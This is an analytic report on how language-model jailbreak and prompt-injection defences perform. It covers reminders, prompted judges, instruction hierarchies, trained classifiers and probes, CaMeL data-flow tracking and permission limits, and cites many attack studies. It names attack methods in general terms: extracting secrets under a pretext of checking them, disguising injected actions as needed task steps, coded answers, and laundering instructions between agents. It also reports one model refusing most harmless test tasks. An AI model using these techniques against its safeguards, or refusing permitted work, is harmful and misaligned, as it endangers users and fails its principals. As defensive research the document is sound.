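The government's case reached the public largely through press reports. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays Politico's report that a series of prompts had extracted restricted information related to cyberattacks, and Semafor's report that officials suspected a group linked to China of having used the same method. The evidence for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputed it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also accused the company of releasing the model without waiting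 for a planned government review body. The export controls are therefore weak evidence of how serious the technical finding was.

Whether the requests were a jailbreak depends on which part of the output is considered. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should allow and block. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities is allowed, so getting the model to do that was not a jailbreak. The exploit demonstration probably was one, because developing exploits is blocked. The list also has an intermediate category, finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find. Anthropic considers this mostly defensive but blocks much of it as a "safety margin", to reduce the chance that something more dangerous gets through.

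Anthropic's main defence was that the finding gave attackers nothing new. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If the tests were fair, this is a good argument that the finding added little danger, but it isn't evidence that the safeguard worked.

The company has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would presumably get that rating, so the scale suits Anthropic's position in the dispute. But the scale also measures what an answer adds to an attacker's abilities, which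 the judges in the jailbreak studies didn't.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Defenders had already complained about the original safeguards. *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, published by CyberScoop, describes security workers joking on launch day that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks. After the model's return, Moussouris was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails". Anthropic's announcement gives a success rate for the new classifier but no figure for the additional harmless requests it blocks, so outsiders can't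 weigh one against the other.

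## Defences that tell the model about jailbreaks

The simplest defence against jailbreaks is to tell the model about them. A developer can add a warning to the system prompt in a minute, without retraining the model or building a separate classifier like the ones that guard Fable 5. Early defences of this kind lowered attack success rates, sometimes by a lot, but mostly in tests against attacks that weren't adapted to get around the defence.

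### Reminders, examples and questions about intent

Self-Reminder, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, puts the user's message between two short instructions to be responsible and avoid harmful content. The second instruction presumably helps because the attacker's words would otherwise be the last ones the model read before answering. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes the method as highly effective against hand-written jailbreaks, but says its performance against the best attack methods of the time was unknown. Researchers still compare newer defences with it, as *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) does.

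Wei and colleagues' In-Context Defense instead shows the model a few harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before it reads the user's message. Models tend to continue patterns in their input, so the examples make another refusal more likely. *PrimeGuard* (2024) notes that examples can also make a model more susceptible to jailbreaks. An attacker with enough room in the prompt could therefore counter the developer's example refusals with examples of compliance. The false memories that Peigné and colleagues gave their laboratory agents work much like the developer's examples.

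A third method, intention analysis, has the model work out what the user really wants before it answers. Zhang and colleagues designed it for jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request, and *PrimeGuard* says it makes models safer against them. The extra step delays every answer, even to harmless questions.

### A second copy of the model as judge

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sends each message to two copies of a model at once. One copy starts writing an answer, which the system holds back. The other is prompted to act as a judge, and receives the message inside an instruction to look for harm. If the judge replies "No", the system releases the answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that names the part the judge flagged. The one-word reply takes so little time that over 95% of ordinary prompts had no added delay in three of the four set-ups.

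The researchers wrote two versions of the judge's instruction. In the direct version, the judge must pick out any part of the message that breaks safety policy or attempts a jailbreak. In the intent version, which includes two worked examples, the judge must first summarise what the user wants. The table gives attack success rates averaged over ten attack methods, and the share of 805 ordinary prompts that the system answered.

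| Model and version of the judge | Attacks, no judge | Attacks, with judge | Ordinary prompts, no judge | Ordinary prompts, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 65.5% | 59.8% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5, intent | 65.5% | 23.6% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4, direct | 31.5% | 5.0% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4, intent | 31.5% | 9.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

GPT-4 did well with either version, but GPT-3.5 depended heavily on the wording. It let through 98% of a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online with the direct version, but only 1.5% with the intent version. When GPT-3.5 simply answered these jailbreaks, it complied with only 26%, so it was much better at refusing them than at recognising them with the direct version. Even when summarising the intent, GPT-3.5 missed 86% of attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.

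For nine of the ten methods, Wang and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the success rates include some useless answers. The attacks also targeted the answering model, not the judge. The researchers then trained small models specifically for judging and report that these resisted adaptive attacks, but this finding about trained classifiers doesn't apply to a general model given an instruction.

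### What a warning changes

A model that refuses more attacks after a warning may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Then

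$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower $c$ means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Across 13 models, system prompts mostly changed $c$. Average $c$ was 0.302 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 with prompts that put answering first, and every model shifted in the same direction. More detailed instructions also made models more willing to refuse, but $d'$ barely changed (2.36 for vague instructions and 2.41 for the most detailed).

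Suppose $d'$ stays at 2.4 and $c$ falls from 0.553 to 0.302. The refusal rate then rises from about 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones, so the model blocks more harm but also turns away more harmless users. The laboratory agents that Peigné and colleagues told to be alert were a more extreme case.

A warning that describes a particular disguise might help a model recognise that disguise, but the study couldn't show this because it used ordinary requests, not jailbreaks. The three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, against 850 for the ten open-weight models. The result is still a good reason to distrust any test of a defensive prompt that reports only how many attacks the prompt stopped.

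### Attackers who adapt

Reminders, examples and prompted judges all rely on a model to interpret both the developer's warning and the attacker's message, so the attacker can use the message to comment on the warning. The attacker might claim that the warning doesn't cover this case, or that obeying it properly requires the forbidden answer. Nasr and colleagues trace the problem to the first chatbot products, where developers tried to switch off a feature with a line in the prompt and attackers switched it back on with another line.

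*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler example, in which one model tried to extract three secrets from another model's system prompt, learning from each reply. The attacking model asked for help with a program and obtained a fragment of the instructions. It then presented the program as a check that the secrets were properly hidden, a check that would need the real secrets to work, and obtained nearly everything. This is a second-order jailbreak in the wider sense, because the attacking model used the aim of protecting the secrets as the reason to reveal them.

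*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is the best-known test of how well defences work against attackers who adapt. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked 12 published defences. All their attackers followed the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. In the search version, a language model rewrote promising attacks. In the reinforcement-learning version, training also improved the attacking model itself. A third version used the target's internal calculations to choose changes to the text, and in the fourth, more than 500 people competed for a share of $20,000.

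| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a defensive text tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | Every case tested |
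| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% for an attacker that knew the defence |

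The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. With the fixed attacks in a standard test, Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. People and the search method both attempted a selection of scenarios. The people together succeeded in all of them, and the search method succeeded in 69%.

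Few of these attacks needed to turn the defence against itself. The defensive prompts mostly failed because they added too little protection. Many successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching made the attacker's task look like a necessary step in the user's task, so repeating the user's request didn't help. One attack that got past RPO used an ordinary cover story about fiction. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with a defensive prompt and without one. The clearest exception was MELON, where the attacking model, given information about how the defence worked, wrote text that told the target model to behave innocently during the check.

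The experiment gave attackers generous computing resources and, in some cases, the detector's confidence score, so the rates describe what a determined attacker could do rather than a typical user. Of the twelve defences tested, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten dealt with prompt injection. The researchers did not test Self-Reminder, In-Context Defense, intention analysis or SelfDefend. The attacks broke RPO, whose wording an optimiser had chosen, so a plain reminder would probably fail too, but this is an inference.

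Later work has confirmed that fixed tests overstate how well a defence works, though not always by as much. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

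Deep and colleagues measured how long prompt-based defences lasted, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round. Rules against revealing credentials failed almost completely in round 49, tags marking the user's text as data in round 84, labels ranking the system prompt above the user in round 247, and security rules at both ends of the prompt in round 277. A screen that combined a list of forbidden patterns with a prompted judge failed first, in round 39. Each defence seems to have had only one long run, so small differences between them mean little.

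Each of the five defences that relied on the model eventually broke when used alone, but all five together leaked no secrets in 5,000 attacks. The combination leaked only minor details, such as phrases from the instructions, in 0.5% of the attacks. Combining weak defences may therefore work better than the study's summary suggests, since it says that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. The most successful defence in the study was a fixed program that checked the model's output. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking defences and recommends them in the paper.

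### Ranking instructions by their source

A warning works better if the model has learned to give it priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how far the system's designer trusts its source. On this view, a jailbreak is a user's attempt to override a safety rule that has higher privilege. A model that ranks instructions by privilege doesn't have to decide whether the attacker's argument is good, because a user has no authority to change the rule.

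Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trains this behaviour. Its order of priority runs from the system message through the developer's and the user's messages to the output of tools. Write $C_i$ for the set of replies that would satisfy the instructions at level $i$, and start with all possible replies, $B_0$. At each level, the model should narrow the set if it can:

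$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{if they do not.} \end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it in French, no reply can satisfy both messages. The model should keep the PIN secret, though it may refuse in French if it treats the language as a separate instruction.

For training, the researchers wrote simple rules that a short program could check, such as never printing a certain word. An attacking model wrote messages to make the target model break each rule, testing them on the target's current version. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the target for following the rule. Because the attacks were new at every stage, the target couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed list.

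Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini in this way and then paid 127 people to attack it, with bounties for success. The table also includes a version in which a second copy of the trained model checked each reply and blocked any that broke the ranking.

| Target | Tasks on which people succeeded | Success per attempt | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
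| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After training, with a judge | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

The training transferred to safety rules, although it included no jailbreaks for harmful content. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the model's unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Its scores on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same, but its answers to ordinary requests became slightly less popular. Repeating the system's instructions after the user's message helped the original model much more than the trained one. Such additions gave the trained model small gains but larger losses in general ability, and some also made it less robust.

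An attacking model trained against the finished version still improved steadily, so the weakness had been reduced but not removed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) offers a partial explanation: even a model that has learned to rank the system's rule above the user's request can internally give the request more weight.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction whenever it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, so an attacker can also try to make a forbidden request look compatible. Examples include the request to check that secrets were hidden and the attacks presented as a necessary step in the user's task. Training a model to rank sources doesn't by itself teach it to recognise a conflict that an attacker has disguised.

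OpenAI has since trained attackers on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and its targets against each other, and reports that this made GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injection. The attacker was trained less on obtaining forbidden content or attacking over several turns, so the result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. The Google DeepMind researchers had 16 copies of an attacking model share notes while searching for text that would make a target model take an unwanted action. The action was harmless, such as recording a blood-pressure reading when the user had asked for a tutoring session. Safety training gives a model no reason to refuse such an action, so the test measures only whether the model can keep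 to the user's instructions. The table shows how often the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded within a given number of tries across 100 scenarios.

| Target | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
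| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon is clearly harder to mislead than the other models, but attacks still succeeded in a third of the scenarios. None of the three older Gemini models, when used as attackers, succeeded against Argon within 150 tries. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the figures don't describe the finished product, and they concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The strongest attacker did better than the others partly because it was good at making the unwanted action look like something the user's task required, which is the weakness described above.

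Some developers now make narrower claims for their defences. *RAISED* (2026) claims protection only against fixed injections. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attacking program got no successes to learn from. They don't count this as evidence for their defence, because a failed search doesn't show that no successful attack exists.

### Filters that look for strange or familiar text

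Other defences look at the form of a message and ignore its meaning. The best known measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading those before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Some automated attacks add a string of apparent nonsense to a request, whose tokens might each have a probability of 1 in 5,000. The filter described in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (2024) blocks anything above a set threshold, which would stop such a string easily.

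Paraphrasing the message also breaks these attacks, because a nonsense string that works only letter for letter won't survive rewording. A related defence makes random changes to several copies of the message and combines the model's responses. According to *All in How You Ask for It*, these methods work better against nonsense strings than against jailbreaks in natural language.

Second-order attacks often consist of ordinary prose, such as a summary of a safety paper or a request to grade harmful texts. This prose is about as predictable as other professional writing, so a perplexity filter has nothing unusual to detect. A faithful paraphrase would also keep the false purpose that makes the request seem acceptable. These are inferences from how the defences work, and paraphrasing may work better than they suggest. Willison described hostile text written in the style of a model's reasoning,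 which lost most of its effect when researchers reworded it. But Peigné and colleagues' agents reworded an attack as they passed it on, and it sometimes still caused the accident.

The evidence on lists of known attacks is more direct. In one of Deep and colleagues' examples, the target blocked a request that used the usual name for the system prompt, and the attacker made progress by calling the prompt something else. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that fooled the detectors weren't obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user. One looked like a routine company policy, and a detector could catch such texts only by also flagging many real policies.

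### False alarms

A judge that seems accurate in testing can be wrong in most of its alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that a judge catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. Of 100,000 prompts, 100 are attacks, and the judge catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

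$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9%. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, 99% of the same judge's alarms would be correct. *AttentionDefense* (2025) describes setting a detector's threshold so that more than 99% of its alarms are correct, to avoid disturbing users. Such a figure says little about a product in use unless attacks are about as common there as they were in the test.

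SelfDefend gives some idea of realistic false-alarm rates. The GPT-4 judge flagged 3.2% of the 805 ordinary prompts with the direct instruction and 0.5% with the intent instruction. If each version caught 95% of attacks, and attacks were again 1 in 1,000, about 3% of the direct version's alarms and about 16% of the intent version's would be correct. Wang and colleagues reasonably call the effect on ordinary users small, since few would see a refusal. But a company that suspended every user who set off an alarm would mostly suspend innocent people.

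A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's mistakes. Another judge with the same error rates, looking only at the flagged prompts, would again flag about 90 of the 95 attacks but only 10 of the 999 harmless prompts, so 90% of the prompts flagged twice would be attacks. But two language models with similar training will probably misclassify the same prompts, so the real gain would be smaller.

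An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Someone who wanted to stop assistants from summarising a web page could add an obvious jailbreak to its comments. A judge that screened the whole page might then block every user who asked for a summary. This should be easier than a successful jailbreak, because the text only has to look like an attack. Even a well-known attack that no longer works would do. Lowering the judge's threshold to catch subtler attacks would make false alarms even easier to cause. A model that ranked its instructions well could ignore the comment and summarise the rest, if the judge had not already blocked the page.

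Guo and colleagues measured something close to this. They had an attacking model rewrite harmless requests to look forbidden, for example in a task where the system message said a password was not confidential. GPT-5 mini failed about a fifth of these tasks before training and none afterwards. However, the training had included similar tasks, and the model's score on a separate test of over-refusal stayed about the same. Training without the harmless tasks made the model slightly more resistant to attacks (95.7% against 94.1%), but lowered its score for avoiding over-refusal from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%.

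## Defences that do not rely on the attacked model's judgement

Even a model that ranks its instructions well has to read the attacker's text and decide what to do with it. Developers can move that decision outside the model. A separately trained classifier can block the model's harmful output. A program that tracks where data came from can stop an untrusted document from determining an agent's actions. Limits on permissions can keep a deceived agent from doing much damage.

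### Trained classifiers and probes

Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their chemistry version permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote example questions and answers of both kinds to train the classifiers. The researchers then produced more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also trained the classifiers on new jailbreaks that the model wrote from descriptions of old ones.

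They trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer while the model is writing it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

A prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks by people competing for up to $15,000, but it also refused too many harmless requests. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreaks it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* adds that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a subject. This was presumably in a later round, since the original paper reports none.

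*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps in this design. An attacker could get a forbidden request past the first classifier by scattering it among harmless material, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request, so it can use the request to interpret the code. It also took 50% more compute to run.

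To bring the cost down, the researchers put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. The cheap check in their final version is a probe, a small formula that reads the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. At token $t$ the probe calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability of harm. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. For one model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for running even a small separate model. In training they averaged the score over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd word from setting off the alarm.

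The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a trained classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores then determines whether to refuse. Out of 100,000 exchanges, 50 would end in a refusal. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier make different mistakes.

The table compares the systems. An attack is "serious" if, according to an automatic grader, it got answers at least half as complete as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

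| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. The final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, if the 2025 design still adds about 24%. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, against 0.073% for the 2025 design in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. They contrast it with the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper, which makes the improvement look larger. These rates include any refusals of dangerous requests, so the rates of false refusals may be lower.

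The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, we would expect about four serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, but we would see one or none by chance about one time in eight. The combined results for the three newer systems are more convincing, with 8 serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, although the bounties and questions changed between rounds.

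All these figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about. That must help keep refusals low. Cybersecurity is harder, as the extra false alarms from Fable 5's new classifier suggest.

### What a check on the output can catch

Posing as a safety researcher changes the request much more than the answer, so a classifier that reads the answer doesn't have to determine whether the user is really a researcher. The classifier also has no task to finish that might outweigh the harm.

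Two tests of second-order attacks fit this account. In Unit 42's test, filters that checked both prompts and responses stopped most attacks. Lin and colleagues used Llama Guard only on prompts, and it barely affected attacks built on papers about defences. The two tests also used different attacks and filters, so the difference in results may not be due to checking responses.

An output check that ignores the user's purpose will also block honest researchers, unless the developer establishes who they are outside the conversation.

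A probe might detect signs in a model's activations that it had recognised the harm, as Wu and colleagues' agents sometimes did. The probe would have less to detect if the model never recognised the harm, as may have happened with the paper summaries. Nobody seems to have tested probes in either case, so it is unclear whether they would help here.

A short secret is much harder to catch than a set of instructions, because a general classifier cannot distinguish a password from any other eight random letters. Stopping an answer partway can withhold the rest of a long recipe, but a password may be complete before the classifier's score changes, especially if the score is an average over many tokens. During the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a software fault let up to 128 further tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which is enough for a paragraph of chemistry and many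 times the length of a password.

A simple program given the secret can search every output for it, and this kind of check was the most successful defence in Deep and colleagues' study. The check would miss a secret that leaks through a pattern in harmless answers, as the four-digit numbers did in Fairoze and colleagues' experiment.

Actions are difficult for a different reason. Forwarding an invoice is harmless if the user asked for it and harmful if a stranger did, but the action looks the same in both cases. Some classifiers look for the stranger's instruction instead. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of one, PIGuard, on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all the fixed attacks, which had worked less than 10% of the time without it. But it also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks adapted to the system still worked 8.2% of the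 time.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Data-flow tracking doesn't try to recognise attacks. CaMeL, the best-known design, builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and another read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's parts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date in a letter and add it to a calendar. The planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but never the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, gets the date and creates the calendar entry. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. To get the date, the interpreter gives the letter to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a value. It records where each value came from and attaches that record to anything it computes from the value. Before each action, it can check the records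 against a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to outside addresses.

If the letter also contains an instruction to delete the calendar, the instruction has no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the letter. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. Rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker, whereas adaptive rewording broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

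The records have to be kept outside the models. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model mixes its inputs together, so nothing in its output shows which input a particular word came from. CaMeL avoids this problem by marking everything the quarantined model produces from untrusted text as untrusted. The method would be harder to apply between organisations because they usually keep separate logs.

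CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, but that test has only one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked whether a system is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL. Write $u$ for the user's request, $d$ for an untrusted document and $P$ for the planning model. A single agent follows the plan $P(u)$, which doesn't depend on $d$. But if the first agent puts something from the document into its message $m(u, d)$ to a second agent, the second agent's plan is

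$$P(m(u, d)),$$

which does depend on $d$. Each agent has followed its own rules, and the stranger's text has become an instruction on the way between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source is open to it.

In one demonstration, an orchestrator had one agent fetch data on job applicants and another send a summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database did not change the plans of the orchestrator or the agent fetching the data, but it led the agent sending the summary to also email the data to an outsider.

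The multi-CaMeL defence splits every message between agents into an instruction and named values. Anything that came from a tool must be kept out of the instruction and passed as a named value, which the receiving planner can use in its program but can't read. The interpreter enforces this separation.

To test Multi-CaMeL, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack. The table gives the other results.

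| Model | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, CaMeL in each agent | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Harmless tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
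| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of which used boundary laundering. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker targeting this weakness would probably have succeeded more often. Multi-CaMeL's protection should depend less on the choice of attack, because it follows from the design.

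Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional performance loss from multi-CaMeL as modest. That is fair for Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks than they did with CaMeL in each agent. GPT-5.5 lost about 20 percentage points compared with no defence, with no measurable security gain, because none of these attacks had worked on it undefended. Fable 5 scored low mostly because it refused harmless tasks. It declined 52 of the 97, possibly because it associated the test with attacks, and on the rest it completed 91.1% without a defence and 84.4% with multi-CaMeL. The loss also varies with the type of task, and on a set of industrial maintenance tasks GPT-5.5 dropped only from 87.5% to 79.5%.

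Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a letter mentions an attachment, an ordinary agent can open it, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if its program provided for one. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have this problem constantly. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got their planner to write programs with about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program dealt with situations that didn't arise. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

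Checking the origin of each value also reduces the number of tasks completed. *SPA* (2026) reports that a design that planned ahead but made no such checks let through only four of 949 attacks. Adding the checks stopped those four but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because they rejected plans that passed untrusted text to a sensitive tool.

An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can still feed it false information. A misleading letter can put the wrong date in the calendar, and a fake button can send a computer-using agent down a branch meant for something else. Foerster and colleagues call the second case branch steering. Policies on values can catch some of these errors, but the multi-CaMeL experiments used no policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter also misses some indirect influences of one value on another. The software therefore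 doesn't yet provide all the protection the design is meant to give.

### Limits on permissions and human approval

A confused deputy can misuse only the permissions it has, so a developer can limit the damage by granting fewer. Ko and colleagues list the usual measures, which include running the agent in an isolated environment, restricting the files it can open and asking a person to confirm actions with serious consequences. The developer works out which actions the task needs, then uses ordinary software to block the rest and to require approval for any needed action that is risky. When one agent delegates a task to another, the same limits should apply to the second agent. If ServiceNow's agents had been able to read only what the ticket's author could read, they could not have read the confidential ticket, however persuasive the text was.

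*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports an unusually demanding test of such limits. The test inserted the attacker's chosen actions directly, as if the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been completely taken over, so it didn't depend on deceiving the model. The attack achieved its aim in 18 of 609 runs (3.0%). In separate runs with working agents, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 58.8% of banking tasks and 86.7% of office tasks while under attack. Progent, another permission system, scored about the same.

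Because the test assumes that the model has already failed, a more persuasive attacker wouldn't raise the 3.0%. An attacker who knew the limits could do better by choosing an aim that the agent's permissions allow, such as getting an agent that must be able to send email to send the wrong one.

Human approval is meant for such cases, but none of these studies measured how often people approve something they shouldn't. Someone who has confirmed 200 harmless requests in a week is unlikely to read the next one closely, so approval probably works best when the system rarely asks for it. The request should also show the action itself, including the actual recipient and text, because a deceived model's summary may repeat the deception.

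### An agent with invoices and a password

Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads supplier invoices and enters the totals on a password-protected accounting site. One invoice contains a request to reply to the sender with the password.

A classifier for dangerous content would not flag the invoice. One trained to detect injections might catch the line, but it might also block a genuine invoice containing a request for the firm to confirm its account details. If the agent wrote a reply, a program that searched it for the password would block it only if the password appeared letter for letter.

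With data-flow tracking, the agent would plan from the employee's request alone to read the invoice, find the total and enter it. The plan has no step for sending email, so the supplier's line in the invoice could not make the agent send one. If a second agent handled the accounting site, the first would have to pass it the total as a separate value, because pasting invoice text into the request to the second agent could turn the supplier's line into an instruction. The quarantined model that reads the invoice could still be tricked into returning the wrong total.

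Permission limits would keep the password away from the agent. A separate login program could hold it and enter it only on the accounting site, so the agent could not reveal it even if it tried. The firm could also require an employee to approve any email to a supplier and any entry over £1,000. A false total of £900 would still get through all three defences, and the firm would have to find it when checking its accounts.

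### Combining the layers

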